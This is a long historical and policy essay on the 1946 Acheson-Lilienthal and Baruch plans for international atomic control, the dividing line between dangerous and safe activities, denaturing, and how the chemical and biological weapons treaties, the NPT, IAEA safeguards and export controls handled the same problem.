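A clear warning also has to make governments act. John M. Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, doubted that it would. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, his record of a talk with Oppenheimer in April 1946, Oppenheimer seemed to him to have great faith that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the agreement. Hancock wrote that everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament before the war, and other countries had still not prepared. He doubted that even official confirmation would have made them fight, and he called this question "the crux of the issue".

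His example is a good one because the facts about rearmament were clear. After a red light, hesitant governments can no longer use the excuse that they are not sure what a rival is doing. But they may still fear a war, or think the first mine is too small a matter to fight over. The early warning that the Board valued makes this harder, because having years to respond to a mine also gives other states reasons to put off the decision.

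Hancock also preferred more inspection to international ownership. Two of his reasons, according to Wu, were that ownership by the Authority would violate the rights of private enterprise, and that no country would accept it where uranium was a by-product of mines important to its economy. Acheson answered that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Hancock disagreed, and they did not settle the question. One alternative plan would have let states keep their mines under "reasonable regulations" or a strict system of accounts.

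Mines that produce uranium as a by-product are a serious problem for the red-light argument. If a company digs for gold and the ore also contains uranium, the mine's existence does not prove a violation, and somebody has to check where the uranium goes. The Board's example of an activity that is itself evidence of a violation works only for a mine with no other purpose. Accounting for the uranium would suit a mixed mine better, but it brings back the task the Board wanted to avoid, determining whether an owner was running a lawful operation in an unlawful way.

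Fred Searls, the mining engineer on Baruch's delegation, doubted that the Authority could manage all the sources of raw material. The Board had relied on advice that rich deposits occur only under very special geological conditions, which would keep the area to be watched fairly small. Prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. A forbidden mine in an unexpected place is still a violation, but it is less likely to be noticed.

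Ownership still has an advantage over inspection, because an owner can design a plant so that theft is easy to detect, while inspectors must take the plant as they find it. The Board expected the Authority to avoid deposits that were hard to audit and to choose its enrichment method partly for ease of control.

### Biological weapons: a rule against the purpose

Later treaties on other weapons did not follow the 1946 plan. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 states parties, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, a state may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and delivery systems designed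 to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

The prohibition does not list forbidden organisms or set a limit in grams. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but growing the same culture to prepare an attack is unlawful. A rule based on purpose suits biology because many dangerous organisms occur in nature, and doctors and vaccine makers need to handle them. A limit on quantity would achieve little, since a tiny sample can multiply in days. The prohibition extends to any agent, so it also covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972.

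A ban based on purpose has the drawback the Board predicted for reactors. If 50 laboratories grow anthrax and one of them is making a weapon, the discovery of any one laboratory again indicates only a 2 percent chance of a weapon there. The type and quantity of an agent can help, since a vaccine laboratory would struggle to justify several tonnes of anthrax, but a small, well-chosen stock may fit either purpose. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention has no inspectorate to investigate ambiguous cases, so it is hard to say how much of that failure was due to the purpose test itself.

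### Chemical weapons: a purpose test with lists and limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines what it bans by purpose. Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

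A second condition makes intentions easier to check. A chemical's type and quantity must be consistent with its stated purpose, which OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the principle of consistency. An inspector can't see what the manager of a waterworks intends, but can compare the amount of chlorine in its tanks with the amount a waterworks of that size uses.

The treaty then adds three schedules, which list chemicals that need special checks. Their order roughly reflects how dangerous the chemicals are as weapons and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin, has the strictest rules. OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019) reproduces the guidelines for this schedule. The criteria are whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used a chemical as a weapon, or whether it otherwise has high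 potential for prohibited use.

For these chemicals the negotiators set limits that can be applied without judging motives. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and to acquire no more than that in a year. The permitted purposes are also narrower: research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection.

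Most of the production must take place at a single small facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels larger than 5 litres may total no more than 500 litres, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check the vessel sizes with a tape measure. A state must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before it opens. Other facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each if the state approves and declares them. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare anything to the OPCW.

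Some invented cases show how the purpose test and the limits combine.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| A university makes 60 grams of sarin in a year for medical research | Lawful, with no declaration |
| A drug company makes 4 kilograms of sarin in a year for research | Lawful if the state approves and declares the facility and the OPCW can inspect it |
| A state holds 1.2 tonnes of sarin to test gas masks | Violation, even if the purpose is genuine |
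| A large waterworks stores chlorine to treat drinking water | Lawful in a quantity that fits the work |
| An army fills shells with the same chlorine to use as a weapon | Violation |
| An army makes a new nerve agent, on no schedule, for use in war | Violation |

The state with 1.2 tonnes is in much the same position as the owner of an unauthorised mine under the 1946 plan, and so is a government with an undeclared factory that makes sarin by the tonne. In these cases the evidence is physical, and an explanation does not help. The purpose test is needed for chemicals that are either too common to restrict or too new to have been listed.

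The lists have changed slowly. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that states first amended the chemical annex in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, had used a Novichok nerve agent that was on no schedule. The agent was still a chemical weapon, because the definition in Article II does not depend on the lists. But the gap weakened routine checking, since the declarations and limits for Schedule 1 did not apply to it. The OPCW also inspects some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment is versatile enough to make other products.

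### What each method costs

Of the three, the 1946 plan would have produced the clearest evidence, but it was also the most demanding. States would have had to give up their uranium mines and production plants, and an international body would have had to run these well enough that states did not want them back. The Board's definition of danger would also have needed constant revision, because a new way to make bomb material would be lawful until someone extended the ban to it, whereas a purpose test would cover it from the start.

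The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids much of the cost to industry, but it requires declarations, inspectors and a good deal of calculation. Its limits also allow some real capability, since a tonne of nerve agent is far more than a laboratory needs for research. The negotiators accepted that risk, whereas the 1946 Board would have asked for a monopoly.

The choice between these methods seems to depend mostly on how many people have a good reason to carry out the activity. In 1946 hardly anyone outside the bomb project had a plutonium-producing reactor, and one organisation could conceivably have built all the reactors the world needed. Chlorine, by contrast, was already an ordinary industrial chemical when armies first used it as a weapon in 1915. A treaty that treated every unauthorised chlorine plant as a danger signal would have closed waterworks and factories across the world, or put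 them all under one international owner.

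## Denatured fuel and a dividing line that moves

Under the 1946 plan, the Authority would have had to supply national reactors with the same fissionable material that goes into bombs. The Board chose denaturing as a way to do this without giving nations most of what they needed to build a weapon.

### What denaturing was supposed to do

Denaturing, which mixes another isotope into uranium 235 or plutonium, is possible because a reactor and a bomb make somewhat different demands on their material. The mixture can remain good fuel while becoming poor bomb material, and ordinary chemistry cannot take it apart again. (Some AI developers attempt something comparable when they remove dangerous knowledge from a model and keep the rest.)

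In the Department of State report of March 1946, the Board said that no known method could turn denatured material into an effective explosive unless someone first removed the added isotope. It doubted that a more ingenious method could skip this step, and said that finding one would certainly take a very major scientific effort. The Board acknowledged that a state could remove the isotope, but said this would require a good deal of engineering skill and complex plants, on a smaller scale than those at Oak Ridge. It expected "no essential loss" of effectiveness for peaceful uses.

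The Authority would have leased this fuel, not sold it. As the owner, it could have set the conditions of use, and the lease would have given its staff a reason to enter the buildings where the fuel was used. Power reactors would also have used up their fuel, so their operators would have had to come back for more. The Board expected the Authority to deal with governments, which would deal with their own companies and universities.

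Wu concludes that the Board's case for leaving these activities to states relied mainly on denaturing. Without it, any national reactor with enough fuel for a weapon, including every power reactor, would have moved to the dangerous list. The Board also wanted the Authority to keep its own stocks denatured or at low concentration as far as practicable, so that a state seizing a storehouse could not quickly turn the contents into bombs.

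### The correction of 9 April 1946

Readers could not check any of this because the technical facts were secret. Time magazine called the Board's "cryptic statement" on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said the plan would distribute "harmless" materials freely. That was an exaggeration, since the plan required leases, licences and visits, but a natural one for someone who had only the published text.

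General Groves then called together twelve scientists who had worked on the bomb and were still employed by the Manhattan Project or advising it. They included Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. Two of the twelve, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had sat on the Board, so they were correcting how the public had read their own report. The State Department (1946) released the group's statement on 9 April, twelve days after publishing the report.

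The scientists estimated how much time denaturing would buy if a state decided to undo it:

| Situation | Delay before significant bomb production |
|---|---|
| The state has no suitable separation plant | Probably one to three years |
| The state has a plant ready to operate | Some months |
| Outsiders have no reasonable assurance either way | Unwise to count on as much as a year |

The third row describes what governments would often have faced. A hidden plant shortens the delay from years to months, and nobody can tell from the fuel whether such a plant exists. Denaturing was therefore more useful while the Authority's monopoly on separation plants was working well than after a state had broken it. The scientists wrote that a system of control "based solely on denaturing" could not provide adequate safety.

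They also pointed out, correctly, that the March report had never claimed that it could. But they did retreat from the March report's position that denatured material was unusable for effective explosives by any known method. In the April statement they conceded that in some cases denaturing would not completely prevent a weapon, but would reduce its effectiveness "by a large factor". A bomb with a tenth of the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima would still have been far more powerful than any conventional bomb of the time. The scientists were also more cautious about peaceful uses, because the added isotope affected a material's usefulness as fuel. They wanted more experience of atomic power and its economics before anyone put a precise value on the method. They still judged that denaturing would most probably "play a helpful part" within the proposed plan.

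Baruch was less hopeful and, according to Wu, said before the negotiations opened that denaturing had inspired false hopes. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, he said that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing and that denatured materials needed safeguards of their own. He offered states research reactors and tracers, but power production only "to some extent". The commission's first two reports allowed national work with denatured materials only if denaturing proved technically feasible.

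In 1972, Wu described the American position as a bet on a technical forecast, and found that after 25 years the principle "remained undemonstrated in practice". She used it as an example of scientific advice that would not have met the needs of diplomats. That criticism seems fair to the March report, in which the Board based a whole class of safe activities on the principle, but less fair to the twelve scientists, who said within two weeks that the precise estimates would have to wait.

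### What happened to the idea

When Wu wrote, the US government already had evidence that the idea did not hold for plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, American scientists carried out a successful underground test in Nevada in 1962 using reactor-grade plutonium, with a yield of less than 20 kilotons. Reactor-grade plutonium contains a larger share of the heavier isotopes that build up in the fuel of an ordinary power reactor, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center identifies these isotopes as the Board's plutonium denaturants. The government did not declassify the result until July 1977, so for 15 years outsiders discussed the safety of plutonium fuel without knowing about the test.

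The general conclusion is now official. The Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that "virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes" can be used in a weapon, although some are less convenient and efficient than others. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary likewise puts nearly all plutonium in its "direct use" category, for material that could go into an explosive device without further enrichment or conversion into another isotope. This includes plutonium in spent fuel, though the agency recognises that a state would need more time and effort to use it because of the radioactive waste around it.

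Denaturing worked better for uranium. The IAEA classes uranium with less than 20 percent uranium 235 as low-enriched and as "indirect use" material, because it would need further processing before it could be used in a weapon. Ordinary commercial fuel, at below 5 percent, cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and this has kept states and terrorists from using it directly in bombs. The US National Nuclear Security Administration still dilutes highly enriched uranium that the military no longer needs and supplies it to industry for civilian use, according to its publication *DNN Sentinel* (2026).

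Even here the success is partial, because an ordinary reactor produces plutonium, which puts part of the spent fuel on the more dangerous side of the line.

The limit of 20 percent is also a round number on a continuous scale. American officials first allowed exports up to that level on condition that the quantities were small. They did so partly because reactors designed for weaker fuel would have cost more. Later security rules for domestic users exempted any quantity of fuel below 20 percent, based on quality alone, whereas the Board had considered quantity and quality together.

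This matters more now because many new reactor designs need fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, called high-assay low-enriched uranium or HALEU. In June 2024 a group of scientists asked Congress to order a fresh review of its risks by experts from the weapons laboratories. The American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, called redefining the category "ill considered". It objected to a possible new limit of 10 to 12 percent and argued that making a weapon from such fuel would be highly complex, and impossible with some types. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, replied that the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel matter as well as the enrichment level. Her agency planned to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. She added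 that such risk studies are largely classified. Outsiders are therefore poorly placed to judge the dispute, as the readers of *Time* were in 1946.

### A line that "will not stay fixed"

The Board had foreseen that its classification might go wrong in this way. In the Department of State report, it used denaturing to show why the dividing line needed constant reconsideration. Developments that were not impossible in principle might make denatured material usable in bombs. The Board wrote that the line "will not stay fixed" and that no control agency could deserve confidence unless it was qualified to re-examine the line. The Board did not accept the stronger objection that knowledge would change so quickly, perhaps from month to month, that no system of safeguards would be possible.

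One of the main reasons for giving the Authority its own laboratories, including laboratories for atomic explosives, was to re-examine the line. The Department of State report explains that if some other material turned out to be dangerous, the Authority should be the first to know, so that it could extend the safeguards. Baruch kept this feature and proposed giving the Authority the "sole and exclusive right" to do research on explosives.

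A monopoly on explosives research would not by itself have ensured that the Authority was the first to find new ways to make bomb material. Universities and companies would have done most other atomic research, and one of them could have found such a method by accident. The Board therefore proposed that the Authority keep in close contact with outside researchers by exchanging staff with their laboratories and placing some of its own laboratories in different countries. Its licensing work would also help, because engineers who read many reactor designs learn which ones can be misused.

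The arrangement would have made an international laboratory the only lawful place in the world to study better atomic bombs, which was an obvious political drawback. According to Wu, the Authority's right to do this research was one of the points the negotiators had still not settled in September 1947.

Announcing a new danger would also have been awkward, because by adding a material to the dangerous list, the Authority would have told every government that the material was worth having. It could have withheld its reasons, but then states would have had to give up part of an industry on trust. The Board had already faced a small version of this problem when it wanted to keep thorium out of the safe reactors. Wu notes that the Board did not say why, because the scientific explanation was still classified.

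By 1950, four years after the Board drew up its lists, the line between dangerous and safe activities might already have needed to move. That year Acheson, by then Secretary of State, asked the US Atomic Energy Commission whether the UN plan still fitted the facts. Sumner Pike, the Commission's acting chairman, answered that no new scientific discovery had altered the situation, but that two projects under way in the United States might. The first might release atomic energy from thorium without natural uranium, in which case thorium might need stricter controls, equal to those on uranium. The second was the hydrogen bomb, and if it worked, governments would have to add tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to the list of "dangerous" materials.

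Pike thought other changes had altered the plan's assumptions more deeply. The Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States had accumulated large stocks of uranium 235 and plutonium, and atomic power was developing more slowly than people had hoped. None of these was a laboratory discovery, so an agency that watched only for new science could have kept an accurate list of dangerous materials while following a plan whose assumptions were out of date.

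### Taking a safe activity back

Adding tritium to a list in 1950 would have been fairly easy because hardly anyone depended on it, but reclassifying a power station that supplies a city is much harder. In the Department of State report, the Board asked how "safe activities, assigned to national hands" could be withdrawn if new discoveries showed them to be dangerous. It said only that it believed such difficulties to be "of manageable proportions".

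In the Department of State report's chapter on organisation, the Board suggested that some changes to the dividing line might need the approval of individual nations and others that of a UN body such as the Security Council, while the Authority could make the rest itself. Each option has a drawback. If every state must agree, the one with the most reactors can refuse. In the Security Council, five powers have a veto. Baruch wanted to remove it only for states that broke the agreement, so his proposal would not cover a state with a valid licence. The Authority could act fastest on its own, but few governments would let foreign officials close their power stations by administrative order.

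The lease was the Authority's best tool. Under it, the Authority could refuse to send more fuel, let the reactor run down, and recall the rest of its property. This would work reasonably well if the new danger took years to develop, but badly if a discovery suddenly made the fuel already in the country useful for weapons. The state would then be holding material with new military value, and the Authority's demand for its return would draw attention to that value.

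The Board's method of distributing reactors would have made withdrawal even harder. The Board suggested that states bid for licensed power plants. Countries with plenty of coal, oil or water power would bid low, and those with few or expensive alternatives would bid more. This is a sensible way to put reactors where they are most useful, but losing them would also do the most harm there. Suppose one country gets 5 percent of its electricity from licensed reactors and has spare coal plants, while another gets 40 percent and has none. The bidding would tend to produce countries like the second, whose governments would have fought hardest against a new definition.

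Current rules leave much of the decision to individual states. The IAEA's governing board may add new materials to the agency's legal definitions, but under the standard safeguards agreement an addition takes effect for a state only if that state accepts it. The agency has not added neptunium and americium, which it has called "alternative nuclear material", to those definitions, and instead monitors them through a separate scheme with the states concerned. The scheme lets the agency get information without renegotiating the treaty language, but it does not provide the full set of controls.

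Governments have had more success when they could offer a substitute. Operators have converted some research reactors from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium, which let them keep the reactors while giving up the more dangerous fuel. Hiroshima for Peace records that Kazakhstan converted one in March 2022, and that Japan sent 45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Kyoto University facility to the United States. Japan also decided to convert its last research reactor that used highly enriched uranium, at Kinki University.

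No such exchange is possible when the activity itself is dangerous. A state that stops enriching uranium can buy fuel abroad, but it loses its plant and the independence the plant provided. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, point out that the Trump administration insists on zero enrichment in Iran while apparently tolerating the spread of the same technology elsewhere. Such a demand depends more on who is enriching than on the enrichment itself. Iran can reply that other states enrich uranium lawfully, and the argument then returns to intentions, which the Board had hoped to avoid.

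The dispute over HALEU suggests that resistance begins early, since engineers and companies are already defending the 20 percent limit while many of the reactors that need it are still designs. The best time to settle the terms of withdrawal is therefore before the first licence. The Board expected to wait several years before it could fuel any power reactors, which would have left time to write a charter with short licence periods and a promise of replacement electricity for any country that lost a plant. The Board raised the question of compensation only for the uranium and thorium that the Authority would take over at the start, not for reactors that it might later have to close.

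## What became of the division in nuclear diplomacy and law

The 1946 plan never took effect, because the United Nations never agreed on a charter for the Authority. The UN Atomic Energy Commission negotiated from June 1946 until November 1949. The delegates argued mostly about who should own the dangerous plants, when the United States should destroy its bombs, and whether a great power could veto penalties against itself. They spent little time on which activities were dangerous. Later treaties left most of the dangerous work to states.

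### Baruch's changes to the plan

Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. On paper, it widened the Authority's reach to "all phases of the development and use of atomic energy", starting with raw materials. But it kept the division between dangerous and safe activities. The Authority would own or manage whatever was potentially dangerous to world security and would only license and inspect the rest. Baruch described the dividing line as reasonable but "not hard and fast". Even radioactive tracers, which the Board had seen no safety reason to limit, would now come under licensing.

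Baruch wanted less international control over mines than the Board, which had wanted the Authority to own and run them. Mining executives argued against the Board's plan to Baruch, and Wu reports one complaint that an international administration would upset wages and be extremely hard to manage with staff of many nationalities. Baruch's delegation preferred to license private mines and chose the word "dominion" for the Authority's relation to the ore. An American memorandum in July set out a compromise in which the Authority would own all mined uranium and thorium, but states and companies could continue mining. The commission's first report also did not require the Authority to own mines or unmined ore.

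This change removed the plan's earliest warning signal, since a national mine would no longer be a violation in itself. The plan still banned national plants that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities.

Baruch's largest addition was punishment for five offences: illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, wilfully interfering with the Authority's work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Most of these rules prohibit an activity.

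Baruch wanted the penalties to be quick and certain, so he opposed any veto on them. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block action against itself. Acheson's committee and the Board unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. Lilienthal conceded that their plan was only a warning device, and he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. President Truman sided with Baruch.

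### Gromyko's answer and the votes

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June. He proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. He left the system of control to a later agreement and was vague about its form.

In July he said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in parts. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because an owner on Soviet soil would end up deciding matters that belonged to the Soviet state. According to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a press report of his speech to the Security Council in March 1947, he thought that international management would logically end with countries splitting the profits according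 to their shares. The Soviet delegation also described the proposed agency as a trust that the United States would dominate through a reliable voting majority, as a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records. The voting record gave that complaint some basis:

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | UN commission, first report | 10 in favour; the Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
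| September 1947 | UN commission, second report | 10 in favour; the Soviet Union opposed; Poland abstained |
| Summer 1948 | Security Council, resolution to approve the commission's reports | Soviet veto |
| Autumn 1948 | General Assembly, resolution approving the majority plan | 40 in favour, 6 against, 4 abstentions |

The UN Atomic Energy Commission reported an impasse in May 1948 and asked to suspend its work. The General Assembly made it continue until November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, dates the plan's real end to early 1947.

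The Soviet position on inspection changed. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the change through documents from Stalin's files. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. A few weeks later the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspection of declared plants, but it opposed stationing inspectors in a country permanently and proposed almost nothing about undeclared plants. States would have kept their own reactors and enrichment plants, subject to these periodic inspections. The Board had rejected that arrangement in 1946, but it is roughly the one the world later adopted.

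### How far the division was to blame

The division between dangerous and safe activities was a minor source of disagreement in the talks, where the main disputes were over ownership, inspection, the order of steps and the veto. The commission's Scientific and Technical Committee found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technologically impossible, although its Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because the information was incomplete. Denaturing was the weakest part of the Board's technical case, but it never became a major issue in the talks.

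The Soviet Union rejected international ownership, which was a consequence of the division. If no state could be trusted with a dangerous plant, an international body had to own it, and in practice this meant foreigners running a large industry inside the Soviet Union. The American side had a good argument for this. According to a United Nations record of a General Assembly debate, a supporter of the majority plan argued that if states owned such plants, inspection could be no more reliable than the owners' good faith. The commission's second report proposed that the Authority hold its property in trust for all the signatories and that the treaty settle how to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. These terms were meant to soften the idea, but they did not persuade the Soviet Union.

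The division did more damage through its effect on the order of steps. Raw materials were the first of the Board's three problems, so the Authority's first job would have been a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could make more. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for people who work on AI governance, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe this as a hidden American veto, since Washington could have walked away after the early stages having given up little. The Department of State report of March 1946 stated openly that nearly all the American advantages would disappear, but only once the plan was in full operation, years later.

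Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because it required the United States to disarm before anyone had agreed on how to check the Soviet Union. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The two sides also disagreed about what destroying a bomb meant. The Americans wanted to dismantle the mechanism and use the nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes under international control. A Soviet amendment covered the weapons but not the fuel. By the Board's reasoning, the American side was right, because the fuel is the hardest part of a bomb to make and its owner can build another mechanism around it.

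The veto mattered less than the attention it received would suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. By December, Baruch had also softened his demand about the veto. His draft for the commission, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946), asked the permanent members to agree not to use their veto to protect a violator.

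Soviet secrecy was a harder obstacle, because the plan needed inspectors who could travel freely. McCloy had wondered whether the plan might open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea, because he did not believe an atomic agreement could settle the larger quarrel with the Soviet Union.

Above all, neither the Soviet nor the American government wanted to be without the bomb. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes the American negotiator Baruch's belief that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks overdetermined and think that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. That seems right, so a better list of dangerous activities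 would not have saved the talks, and their collapse is weak evidence against having a list.

### How the dangerous work became national

The United States changed course in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a programme to spread civilian nuclear technology under a new international agency. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb, and American planners worried about a surprise attack with hundreds of them. Sokolski argues that this changed the standard for safety. The Board had asked whether a plant held enough material for one bomb, but now a production activity was acceptable if it could not secretly yield several scores of weapons. In March 1957 the American official Harold Stassen accepted that a government might divert enough material for "twenty, forty or even fifty multi-megaton bombs" without the inspectors noticing. He thought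 the remaining arsenals on various sides would deter anyone from using them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 as an inspectorate and a promoter of nuclear power. It owned no enrichment plants and had no monopoly.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, fixed this arrangement in law. It recognises five states as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material, called safeguards. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided they comply with the ban on weapons. The treaty neither mentions nor forbids enrichment and reprocessing. Many states read Article IV as covering both, while American officials have often denied that it contains a specific right to enrich. Germany, the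 Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons.

| Activity | The Board, March 1946 | Baruch and the UN majority | Today, for a treaty member without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | Authority only | National mines possible, under the Authority's "dominion" | National, with light reporting |
| Enrichment | Authority only | Authority only | National, under IAEA safeguards |
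| Making and extracting plutonium | Authority only | Authority only | National, under IAEA safeguards |
| Making atomic weapons | Nobody, once the plan was complete | Nobody, once the plan was complete | Forbidden |
| Power reactors | National, on denatured fuel and under licence | National "to some extent" | National, under IAEA safeguards |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts the purpose of nuclear activities. An enrichment plant is lawful until its owner uses it for weapons or hides material from the inspectors. A member may also build the plant lawfully and then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

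The treatment of mining changed most. In the 1940s Western governments knew of few rich uranium deposits, chiefly in the Belgian Congo and northern Canada. Searls, the mining engineer on Baruch's delegation, had disagreed with the Board over whether anyone could manage the world's ore, but Wu considers the later discoveries of uranium more important than that dispute. Prospectors found large deposits in Ontario, New Mexico, Australia, Niger and Namibia, and Kazakhstan is now the largest producer. An Authority that owned every mine in 1946 would have had to keep acquiring new ones on several continents. Under the standard safeguards agreement, inspectors do not apply the full procedures until the uranium is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment. Before then, a state mostly reports its exports and imports.

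### A test by quantity and time

The Board exempted amounts that were small compared with what a bomb needs, but the figure was secret. The IAEA now publishes one. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. It includes an allowance for losses in processing. The agency also sets goals for how soon its inspectors should detect a diversion:

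| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) | 25 kg of uranium 235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium 235 | One year |

The detection goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. They use the Board's combination of quantity and quality, but a large amount of dangerous material now means more frequent inspections rather than the ban on national ownership proposed in 1946. Japan, for example, lawfully keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, over 1,000 significant quantities.

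Material accounting is less effective at large plants, where a small percentage error can amount to a lot of plutonium. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so bookkeeping alone could not rule out a diversion of several bombs' worth. Inspectors add cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking to narrow this gap.

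The other difficulty is time. The IAEA estimates that a state needs only seven to ten days to make weapon parts from plutonium already in metal form, so an inspector could meet the one-month goal and still arrive after the parts were made. The Board had hoped for a year or more of warning.

An enrichment plant raises a problem even when its accounts are perfect. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. For a given batch,

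work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x).

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium 235 in each. If the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium 235 in the waste, the formula gives:

| Product | Work per kilogram of uranium 235 in the product | Share of the work needed for 90 percent |
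|---|---|---|
| 4 percent (reactor fuel) | 132 units | 62 percent |
| 20 percent | 192 units | 89 percent |
| 60 percent | 209 units | 97 percent |
| 90 percent (weapons grade) | 214 units | 100 percent |

Most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning, when the plant removes a great deal of uranium 238. A plant that makes 20 tonnes of 4 percent fuel a year, roughly enough for one large power reactor, does about 105,500 units of this work. One significant quantity at 90 percent takes about 5,400 units. If the owner reconnected the centrifuges to enrich to 90 percent, the plant could make nearly 20 significant quantities a year. This is close to what the Board meant by a solution that needs only "subtle alterations".

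### A line drawn by equipment

In 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The reactor ran on natural uranium and made plutonium in large amounts, so the Board would have put it on the dangerous list. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978.

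The group's members draw their line using two lists of equipment. The first covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear work, such as centrifuge rotors and machines for chopping up spent fuel. Members export these only if the buyer accepts safeguards, and they are supposed to show particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. The second list, adopted in 1992 after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme, covers goods that also have non-nuclear uses. It includes certain frequency changers that operate at 600 hertz or more. These control the speed of electric motors and can drive centrifuges or ordinary high-speed machinery.

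A customs officer can check a frequency against a list without knowing the buyer's plans. But when goods have two uses, the government licensing the export still has to decide whether to believe what the buyer says they are for.

The lists also slow purchases without forbidding anyone to own the equipment. A country that can make its own centrifuges does not need to import them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment industry, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network ordered parts for Libya from a factory in Malaysia, a country outside the suppliers' group.

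### Wohlstetter and the claim to equal rights

In 1979 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued for restoring a distinction like the one in the 1946 report. He thought governments had come to treat almost anything labeled civilian as safe. Under the rules, a state could stockpile separated plutonium, prepare the other parts of a weapon and come within days or weeks of a bomb without clearly breaking a promise. An inspector could accurately report that all the plutonium was in place, but the report would give no useful warning.

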